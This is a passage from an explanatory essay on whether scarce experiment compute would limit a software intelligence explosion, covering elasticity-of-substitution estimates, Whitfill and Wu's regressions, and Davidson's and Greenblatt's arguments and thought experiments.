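Only the bottom row shows an explosion, and its numbers are too large to take literally. At σ = 1 the feedback is dying out, but when algorithms have become a hundred times as efficient, progress is still fifteen times as fast as before automation. In that case, a forecaster could correctly predict "no software intelligence explosion" and still be badly wrong about how much time would be left for alignment work.

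Even the rows with a ceiling include a substantial burst of progress. When σ is 0.83, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes less than a fifth of the time it would at the earlier pace. When σ is 0.7, it takes about half the time. Progress then slows sharply, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort is already close to its ceiling.

These bursts come mostly from the sudden arrival of AI labour, and the feedback afterwards only slows their decline. Feedback accelerates progress only while r × s is above 1. If α is a half and σ is below 1, s starts at a half and falls as labour grows, so r has to be above 2 for feedback to accelerate progress even at the start. With an r of 4, the acceleration would last until labour reached 243 times today's level if σ is about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), but only 13 times if σ is 0.7. If research were automated gradually, it could go through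 such a period of acceleration before AI systems did all the work.

Cunningham and colleagues call temporary accelerations of this kind "growth spurts" and show that they can arise without a shortage of experiments. Suppose a model needs two processes, AI systems can improve only one of them, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. Once the improved process uses almost no compute, improving it further barely reduces the total. Some improvements, such as keeping chips busier, also have natural limits.

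For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion by what happens as A grows without limit, so a temporary rise in the growth rate does not count. Its model also shows that a ceiling need not be permanent. The scarce input in the model is human labour on tasks that AI cannot yet do. At any moment, this labour limits research in the same way that scarce experiments do in the CES function, but AI keeps learning to do more of the tasks. In the baseline calibration, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold, so progress can keep accelerating even though research tasks are complements. If experiments are the scarce input, a higher ceiling would have to come from more compute or from methods that depend less on compute.

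Whitfill and Wu's conditions also describe what happens over an unlimited future, which makes σ = 1 look like a sharper dividing line than it is. At α = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.99 implies a ceiling with about thirty digits, while an elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling. The two cases would look the same over any amount of progress that matters for alignment.

### Limits that have nothing to do with σ

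The law of motion allows any speed of progress, given enough research effort. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible, because some work has to happen in sequence. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it. They would first have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

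Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, adds a second limit on research effort: the technology for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but the calculations within each experiment still have to wait for earlier ones. If the technology for organising research improves as fast as the supply of research inputs grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than overall technology, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. This limit could apply even if labour were a perfect substitute for compute. Nobody has measured it, but AI researchers who start with identical knowledge and share every result may be much easier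 to coordinate than people.

Ord reaches a related conclusion by considering how long each round of the feedback loop takes. In each round, an AI system produces an improved successor that then joins the research. When r is above 1, A in the growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so rounds that include one would have to become much shorter. Progress can also grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, as it does if dA/dt equals A × log A.

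### What changes if compute is not fixed?

The explosion conditions hold experiment compute, K, constant, which is reasonable for a very fast acceleration but not for one that lasts years. If σ is below 1 and labour is abundant, research effort eventually grows at the same rate as K. Under the law of motion, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, then settles at r times that of K. If compute triples every year and r is between 1.2 and 1.9, algorithmic efficiency would rise about fourfold to eightfold a year. Even with a hard bottleneck, software progress could therefore stay within the range of present estimates, though its speed would depend on the supply of chips.

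Faster progress could also pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models both this economic feedback and the feedback between different fields of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software alone, so it matters most if a compute bottleneck has already ruled out a very fast explosion.

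K might also grow without new chips if, as Davidson argues, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If better algorithms reduce it by the same proportion as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, doubling A doubles both inputs to the CES function, and so doubles research effort at every value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1, even if labour and experiments are strong complements.

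Whitfill and Wu's alternative version of the model rules out this way around the limit by counting only near-frontier experiments. It replaces K with a number based on the ratio of a company's research compute to its training compute. Better algorithms don't change that ratio, and more chips wouldn't either if the company enlarged its training runs in proportion.

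## What have attempts to measure the elasticity found?

Whether to count compute or near-frontier experiments as the input matters as much for measuring σ as for predicting an explosion. The only published estimate for AI research itself seems to be Whitfill and Wu's. When they treated compute as the input, AI companies appeared able to replace it with labour quite easily, but when they used the same data with near-frontier experiments as the input, the companies appeared unable to replace experiments with labour at all.

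### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Outsiders can't observe a company's research output well enough to see how it responds to more labour or more compute, so Whitfill and Wu looked instead at what companies buy. They assumed that a company produces its chosen amount of research at the lowest cost. If so, the last dollar it spends on compute must add as much research as the last dollar it spends on staff. Otherwise, it could get more research for the same budget by moving money from one to the other.

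When chips become cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more compute per researcher until that balance returns, and the size of this response reveals σ. For the CES function, the lowest-cost mix is:

K/L = [α/(1 − α) × w/p]^σ

Here w is the cost of employing a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line whose slope is σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

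If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using ten times as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their data run to 2024 for all four companies, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate of σ relies on changes within companies over time rather than differences between them. They count only human staff as labour because they assume AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

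Most of the variables involved guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business data provider that does not separate researchers from other employees. The best wage data came from DeepMind's financial statements and OpenAI's early ones, and they filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for chip speed.

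Errors can bias σ only if they grow or shrink over time. If 60% of a company's staff were researchers in every year, for example, counting all staff as researchers would change the constant but not the slope.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest data were on research compute. Their only figure came from a report by the news site The Information that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. They estimated research compute for all four companies in every year by multiplying that ratio by Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's released models.

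### How one added variable reverses the answer

With compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When they allowed for their uncertainty about the data, the standard error rose to 0.66, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.9. The whole interval is above 1, the range in which the inputs are substitutes.

With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. Even with the larger standard error, the 95% confidence interval extends only to 0.72, which barely includes the 0.7 taken from manufacturing and excludes 1.

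The two estimates imply very different growth in research output. If labour grew a thousandfold while the experiment input stayed fixed, and α were a half, output would rise about 330-fold with a σ of 2.58 and not at all with a σ of zero.

To get the lower figure, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they took to be proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute, T. The price of one such experiment is proportional to p × T, so it can rise even while chips get cheaper. Rearranging the equation gives the same line as before with one extra term:

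ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

An invented example shows why this term matters so much. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold, and training runs also become a hundred times larger. If compute is the input, a tenfold change in relative price has caused a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so σ is 2.

If near-frontier experiments are the input, each one now needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of them per researcher as before, despite the higher relative cost, so σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu's data broadly follow this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

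### The assumption behind the lower estimate

Whitfill and Wu don't think it is obvious which version is right. The version with compute has better data, but they point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

But the lower estimate assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The method relies on observing how companies adjust their use of an input when its price changes, and this assumption rules out any adjustment. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

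If K is always T/3, then T is on both sides of the equation, and only the number of staff is left to explain. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute, given the size of their training runs. They did not, so the estimate was near zero. The equation also accounts for 98% of the variation because it uses T to predict a variable calculated from T.

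The same problem weakens the argument against the version with compute. Any error in the training compute figures is also in the research compute figures, so adding T to the equation can pull the estimate towards zero even if that version is correct.

A change in the ratio of research compute to training compute could explain both results. In the invented example, suppose compute per researcher had risen only tenfold while training runs grew a hundredfold. Companies would then have run a tenth as many near-frontier experiments per researcher when each became ten times as expensive, so σ would be 1. It would also be 1 with compute as the input, because the extra term disappears when σ is 1. Someone who wrongly assumed that research compute had kept pace with training compute would instead estimate σ as 2 with compute as the input and 0 with near-frontier experiments as the input.

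Nobody has published the history of this ratio, and its level in 2024 is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research that year as for its final training runs, rather than a third as much, although the other research included more than experiments. In a Forethought note, Davidson argues that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. If training runs also grew faster than total compute inside companies, the ratio fell, as in the example.

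### How stable are the two estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis in several ways. In the table, the standard errors in brackets allow for uncertainty about the data, except in the last row.

| Version of the analysis | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
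| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using local wages to predict prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case. This is fair for the estimates that use near-frontier experiments, but it overstates the agreement among those that use compute. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour complements, though the 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.13 includes 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1, but its interval includes 0.7. The evidence that compute and labour are strong substitutes therefore depends on the years before 2020 and on one way of pricing compute.

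The last row shows the result of correcting for a different possible bias. If AI researchers became better at using compute, companies would have reason to pay them more and give them more chips, so wages and compute per researcher would rise together even if the higher wages did not cause the increase in compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from wages for skilled workers in each company's area, reasoning that local wages should not affect how AI research works. This made little difference to the results. However, the method cannot correct any errors in the figures for research compute, and for near-frontier experiments the statistical test of how well local wages predicted prices fell just short of the usual standard.

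The data also cover only four companies, and compute, pay and training runs all followed strong trends, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. The analysis assumes that the companies minimised their costs, but they may not have, since a fast-growing company can't hire good people instantly and a large buyer of chips may get discounts. It also treats all labour as alike, so it measures what more researchers would add, not what smarter or faster ones would.

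Neither figure deserves much weight as a value for σ. The more useful finding is that the answer depends heavily on what researchers need compute for. Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive" in September 2026, partly for this reason. Besides the quality of the data, they cited uncertainty about whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs get larger.

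### Estimates from the rest of the economy

Because there is so little evidence from AI itself, both camps have discussed estimates from other industries. Davidson wrote that he had been told economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he didn't name a study. The range probably comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which estimates that the long-run σ for the American economy is between 0.45 and 0.87, equivalent to a ρ between −1.22 and −0.15.

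Knoblach and his co-authors combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They rejected a σ of 1 throughout their analysis and found that most estimates for individual industries were close to the one for the whole economy. The studies disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about technological change. If new machines make workers more productive while wages are rising, an economist has to decide how much of the change in the mix of workers and machines to attribute to the higher wages. Whitfill and Wu faced the same difficulty with AI researchers.

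Erdil and Barnett's value of 0.7 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which builds an estimate for American manufacturing from data on individual factories. When wages rise, a factory can replace some workers with machines. Production can also move from factories that use many workers to factories that use few, so the industry as a whole can substitute more than a typical factory can. Something similar could happen in AI research if companies moved money from projects that need many experiments to projects that depend more on thinking.

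The 2014 working paper found that σ had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and found a slight decline over time. If α is a half, lowering σ from 0.7 to 0.5 would cut the speed ceiling from 5 to 2.

A later review found even less substitution. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies that averaged 0.9. The researchers attributed the high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and a common shortcut that leaves out the condition for how much capital firms should buy. Without these problems, the average would be 0.3.

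The table shows what each estimate would imply for AI research if it applied there, again with α at a half.

| Source | σ | ρ | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2021 | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5 |
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |

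The elasticity of 0.7 that some sceptics use is near the middle of one large review's range and well above the corrected average in the other, so it is not unusually low. Slow adjustment by firms also can't easily explain why the estimates are below 1, because Knoblach and colleagues' range is for the long-run elasticity.

It is much less clear that any of these numbers apply to AI research. Capital in these studies means buildings and machinery, and labour covers every kind of work. Davidson points out that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Over that range, σ hardly affects output, so it is hard to measure. Whitfill and Wu's data are much worse, but they come from an industry where compute per employee changed enormously.

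### What can a company's budget reveal?

Forecasters also need to know how much a little more of each input would add to research today, which they can infer from a company's budget. Cunningham and colleagues prove that if a company minimises its costs, this effect equals the input's share of spending.

Suppose a company spends 67% of its research budget on compute. Buying 1% more compute then costs 0.67% of the budget. If the company minimises its costs, the last dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys, so the extra compute raises research output as much as a 0.67% increase in the whole budget would. That gain is 0.67% if doubling every input doubles output, as the CES function assumes. Cunningham and colleagues argue that budget shares are still informative when a company does not minimise its costs, because they reflect what the company believes each input adds.

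These shares differ greatly between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses official American data in which labour accounts for around 70% of research and development spending. In AI, labour's share is closer to a third. If σ is 1 and the other inputs are fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output about 126-fold with a labour share of 70%, but only tenfold with a share of a third. AI research could therefore gain much less from abundant labour than other research does, even if labour and compute are equally easy to substitute for each other in both.

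Changes in the compute share are evidence about σ, though the share for a single year is not. Under cost minimisation, the ratio of spending on compute to spending on labour is proportional to (w/p)^(σ − 1). As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the compute share should therefore have risen if σ was above 1 and fallen if it was below 1. Whitfill and Wu's regression in effect tests which of these happened.

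### What Ho and Whitfill's calculation shows

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a spending share to estimate the returns to research, r, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Besides the estimates that Chan and colleagues later used, which came from counting research papers, Ho and Whitfill made one from OpenAI's inputs since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

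They assumed that algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate. In the Jones model, this happens when research effort grows just fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The growth rate of research effort is an average of the growth rates of compute and staff, weighted by their shares of spending.

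The growth rates they used are in natural logarithms:

- 1.3 a year for compute, or about 3.7-fold
- 0.85 a year for staff, or about 2.3-fold
- 1.1 a year for algorithmic efficiency, or about threefold

The first estimate of the compute share was 59%, based on reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. The estimate rose to about 75% after counting only research staff and including both stock given to employees and a wider range of research compute. The final figure was the average of the two, 67%. This is close to the 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess in the Inference Magazine essay. Douglas based his guess on his sense, as a researcher, of what compute adds, not on a budget.

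Research effort therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96. Raising the compute share from 59% to 75% only lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93.

An r of 0.96 applies when all inputs to research grow together. If experiment compute stays fixed and σ is 1, r(1 − α) should be compared with 1 instead, and it is 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.32. The same adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r below 1, including the higher ones based on paper counts.

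The adjusted figure is far below 1, and most corrections to the data would not raise it that much. If algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year, the highest rate in the range Cunningham and colleagues report, r would be 2.0 and the adjusted figure about 0.66. Efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year for the adjusted figure to reach 1. Ho and Whitfill also suspect that the estimate of r is too low because OpenAI benefits from outside research, such as academic work, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own. Including that research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r, but probably not threefold.

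The calculation does not by itself show that compute prevents an explosion, because Ho and Whitfill assumed that σ is 1 when they cut r to a third, and their data do not test this assumption. Their estimate of r would be 0.96 at any σ, because it depends only on growth rates and on how the company divided its spending.

The central estimate of r is 0.96. If r is below 1, there would be no lasting explosion even if labour could fully replace experiments, but 0.96 is too close to 1 to be confident that r is below it. The elasticity matters more if r is well above 1.

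### Tests that could measure σ directly

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had already learned most of what they could from past data, and that experiments would now be more informative. They proposed, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improved its algorithms. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials. With random budgets, nobody would have to assume that companies minimise costs or guess how much compute they had used, which are the two weakest parts of the regression.

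Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways AI companies could measure the elasticity. The most informative would be to give teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. Using AI systems for the labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

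We could infer σ from managers' answers about how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is 1, doubling both multiplies progress by the product of the factors from doubling each alone. If the inputs are complements, the combined factor is larger than that product, because each input makes the other more useful. If they are substitutes, it is smaller.

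Doubling the number of researchers would help almost as much at a σ of 0.7 as at a σ of 1, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell the two apart. The survey could rule out a σ near zero, at which doubling either input alone would achieve almost nothing, but it could not settle the argument between Erdil and Davidson. A question about having a hundred times as many researchers would separate the two values clearly, but managers have no experience of a change that large.

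This is another reason, besides price, to use AI labour in such a test. A company can put a hundred times as many AI agents on a project, which it couldn't do with people. It would have to keep the chips that run the agents separate from the chips that run their experiments. It would also need agents that can make good use of the extra effort, or the test would measure their weaknesses instead of σ. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on real AI research problems, gains usually levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then spent much of the extra budget on debugging, retries and near-repeats of earlier experiments, apparently because they lost track of their work as it piled up. The levelling-off alone could be mistaken for the effect of a compute shortage.

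As of early December 2026, no company or research group appears to have published a value of σ from any of these tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility of a compute bottleneck and leaves a full account of compute's role to later research.

The closest thing to the survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, increasing cognitive labour 900-fold. A main conclusion was that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck. But a bottleneck in this everyday sense is compatible with quite different elasticities. With α at a half, the 900-fold increase would speed up research 30-fold if the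 elasticity σ is 1 and about 4.5-fold if it is 0.7.

Two test environments released in October 2026 come closer to the proposed experiments. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and lets the agent decide how to divide it. Researchers can vary the total budget and measure how results change. This shows the return to resources as a whole, so estimating σ would also require limiting experiment compute separately from the agent's thinking.

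*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Each gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip, while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs the experiments. This design varies the quality of the thinking while holding compute fixed, but a test of σ would also need to vary compute.

The other half would be to repeat the comparison with different compute budgets. If better researchers multiplied progress by the same factor whether they had 4, 40 or 400 hours of chip time, that would suggest a σ of 1. If the factor grew with the budget, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements, and if it shrank, that they are substitutes. Even then, the result would apply to frontier research only if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. By Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the final training run for GPT-4.5 used about two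 million times as much chip time as *TasteVal* allows.

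## What are the strongest reasons to think the bottleneck is weak?

Because the measurements are so inconclusive, the case for a weak bottleneck rests mainly on reasons to expect AI research to differ from the industries where economists have estimated σ. Tom Davidson made this case most fully in a 2025 Forethought note, which he describes as rough. He accepts that research needs experiments and that experiments need compute, but argues that abundant labour could get much more out of each unit of compute than estimates from manufacturing suggest.

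### Are other industries a good guide?

Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate from the narrow range of input mixes in economists' data to the far larger changes that automation would bring. As far as he knows, economists use the CES function because its mathematics is convenient, not because data support its exact shape.

But σ could be either lower or higher outside the observed range, so doubts about extrapolation justify considering a wider range of values, not expecting a higher one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly warns that the standard model of research can overstate progress if forecasters simply scale up the number of researchers.

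Davidson's next argument does favour a higher value, because estimates that cover longer periods tend to find more substitution, and σ = 1 describes long-run economic growth fairly well. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that a business at first has to fit extra workers into its existing methods, but over time it invents methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A company with millions of AI researchers might likewise gain little until it reorganised its research around them. Industries take years or decades to make such changes, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might need only days or weeks.

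However, Knoblach and colleagues' long-run range is entirely below 1, and a reorganisation might need experiments of its own. For instance, to learn when a small test predicts the result of a large one, a company has to run some large tests, and faster thinking does not make those finish sooner.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate any experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. In principle, then, labour can replace compute completely, and no ceiling holds when labour is unlimited. Davidson presents this as a toy example. In practice, AI researchers also run on chips, and they would use far more compute simulating an experiment than running it.

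Another difference is that economists' estimates describe what happens when a firm has more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027, who asked eight AI researchers how much talent matters. The researchers compared a company where everyone was as good as its median employee with one where everyone was as good as its best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast at the second company.

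A factor of six exceeds the speed ceiling of five that σ = 0.7 implies when labour and compute have equal weight. However, the comparison starts from a company without any of its best people, so a real company would gain less.

How better researchers speed up research also matters. If each one does the work of many ordinary researchers, the effect is the same as increasing L, and the ceiling doesn't change. But learning twice as much from every experiment is equivalent to doubling K, which doubles the ceiling. Davidson's argument depends on researchers learning more from each experiment, a gain that the Inference Magazine essay predicted would be small for the biggest experiments.

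### What could unlimited labour do with today's chips?

One of the arguments Davidson ranks as more important concerns the speed ceiling, which is how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today with no extra compute. He rejects a ceiling below 10 times the current pace and has some doubts about one below 30 times, but most economic estimates imply a ceiling below 30 times.

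Davidson bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do. It could optimise every part of the software, invent better algorithms, design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and run experiments at a smaller scale where that is good enough. He thinks that a washing-machine factory has far fewer opportunities like these, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck in AI.

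Some of these gains are limited. Stopping a failed experiment early, for example, can save no more than the compute it had left to use. But several modest gains could multiply into a large one. One of the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that abundant labour could double the speed of experiments in each of four ways: less precise arithmetic, better model architectures, better training data and better training algorithms. If these gains multiplied, experiments would run 16 times as fast. Yet the same researcher expected overall AI progress to be only about three times as fast.

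Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and thinks that position is worth exploring. Because α and ρ together determine the ceiling, the claim that it must be above 30 amounts to a guess about ρ, and is only as reliable as the judgement of the people making it.

Davidson's last argument is that AI can improve by several routes and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. A company could get more from existing models through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It could also train new models on the best work of old ones. The company would take whichever route made the best use of abundant labour. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular uses, already depends more on talent than on compute.

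But the routes that need the least compute may also offer the smallest gains. Once a company has found the best scaffolding for its model, it will need a better model to make further progress. Training on the work of AI systems requires inference compute to produce that work and more compute to test whether the training helps. One low-compute route would be enough for a burst of progress, but a software intelligence explosion needs either a route that keeps producing gains or a succession of routes.

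### Davidson's odds of an explosion

Davidson bases his estimate that ρ is between −0.2 and 0 on these arguments. He tentatively gives a software intelligence explosion a 10–40% chance despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from better algorithms.

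This definition is demanding. If efficiency triples every year, a 100,000-fold gain normally takes more than ten years. A company that made five years' progress in one would not meet the definition, but it would have far less time for alignment work than it had planned for.

Most of Davidson's preferred range for ρ would also fail to meet it under fairly ordinary assumptions. In the earlier example, r is 1.5, α is a half and automation multiplies labour a thousandfold. If efficiency had been tripling every year beforehand, the 100,000-fold gain would take almost exactly a year at a ρ of 0, about 17 years at −0.1, and more than a century at −0.2. Even at −0.2, efficiency would rise about 40-fold in the first year.

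Higher returns to research or more labour would shorten these times. Still, the times help explain how Davidson can argue at length for a weak bottleneck while still thinking an explosion is less likely than not. He isn't sure he disagrees with the Epoch researchers about the overall odds.

### Compute has already grown much faster than labour

Greenblatt has a separate objection to strong complementarity, based on how unevenly the inputs to AI research have grown. He estimated that compute for experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the present era of AI. Labour at the frontier had grown by a factor of only 1,000, or perhaps 10,000. If compute and labour were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made adding more of one of them almost useless.

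Suppose that labour and compute had equal weight in 2012 and that compute then grew 100,000 times as much as labour. If σ is 0.7, 1% more compute would now raise research output by less than 0.01%. AI companies would be wasting nearly all the money they spend on extra chips for experiments.

Alternatively, suppose the inputs have equal weight today. In 2012, 1% more labour would then have raised output by less than 0.01%, so hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt doesn't believe this either. The problem is much smaller if the inputs are weak complements. If ρ is −0.2, the same calculations give about 0.09%, which is low but easier to believe.

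If compute and researchers were complements, cheaper chips could explain only a small part of the increase in compute per researcher. Companies would still have bought more compute per researcher as chips became much cheaper. But at σ = 0.7, a company that minimises its costs would increase compute per researcher 100,000-fold only if compute became about 14 million times cheaper relative to wages, and the actual fall in price was far smaller.

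Greenblatt also questioned treating today's mix of inputs as balanced. He imagined a world with our compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical researcher. A forecaster there could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up Bob's research only about fourfold. That conclusion would clearly be wrong, since a few thousand people in our world do far better than Bob.

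Davidson answered that people in Bob's world could see the imbalance. Bob could not use the compute he already had, so his employer would not pay for more. Real AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both researchers and compute still seem valuable.

Davidson found the historical objection compelling against a simple CES function of labour and compute, and it strengthened his belief that ρ is above −0.2 in that function. He thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown as compute has. He guessed that effective labour had grown only about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and a decline in average quality. If ρ is −0.4 and labour alone grows tenfold, the increase in output from 1% more labour falls from 0.5% to about 0.28%. Both inputs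 would still matter, which is roughly consistent with how companies behave.

Greenblatt suggested another way to rescue the bottleneck view, by giving up the symmetry of the CES function. When σ is below 1, that function limits what extra compute can do without labour as well as what extra labour can do without compute. A one-sided model would limit only labour:

Y = g(K) × m(L)

Here g keeps rising as compute grows, while m levels off once labour is abundant. A company with more chips can always run larger experiments with the same staff. If many small experiments can't replace a large one, more thinking helps only until the experiments are as well designed as they can be. Compute has grown a hundred-million-fold and remained valuable, which is consistent with this model.

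But it implies that if labour and compute grew together for long enough, extra labour would eventually be worthless no matter how much compute there was. Greenblatt considered this possible but a bit wild. Davidson found it less strange, because researchers might learn nothing about very large models from very small experiments, though he doubted that the limit would matter before research was ten times as fast. For the model to support a low speed ceiling, m must also level off not far above the amount of thinking that today's companies have, and Greenblatt saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

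### A year's compute in a week

The 2025 post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also centres on Greenblatt's doubt about that coincidence. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute but have very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
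| Their ability | Median at a frontier company | A frontier company's usual mix | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so each calendar year gives them 50 years to think. The example leaves out any advantage from being able to run a single experiment for decades.

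The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If thinking is about as valuable above the human level as below it, AutomatedCorp should likewise make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is about 20 times as much.

Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do very badly but automation would help only a little has to explain why extra thinking loses its value at about the level companies have now. The alternative is to hold that SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, which means accepting that 800 average researchers could do in a week nearly everything that 4,000 people, including some of the world's best, do in a year.

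One explanation is a CES function with strong complements. If labour is the number of people multiplied by their time, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp. The table shows the consequences if the inputs have equal weight at NormalCorp.

| Elasticity | SlowCorp's progress | AutomatedCorp's progress |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7 | 61 times less than NormalCorp's | 4.7 times more |
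| σ = 1 | 16 times less | 50 times more |

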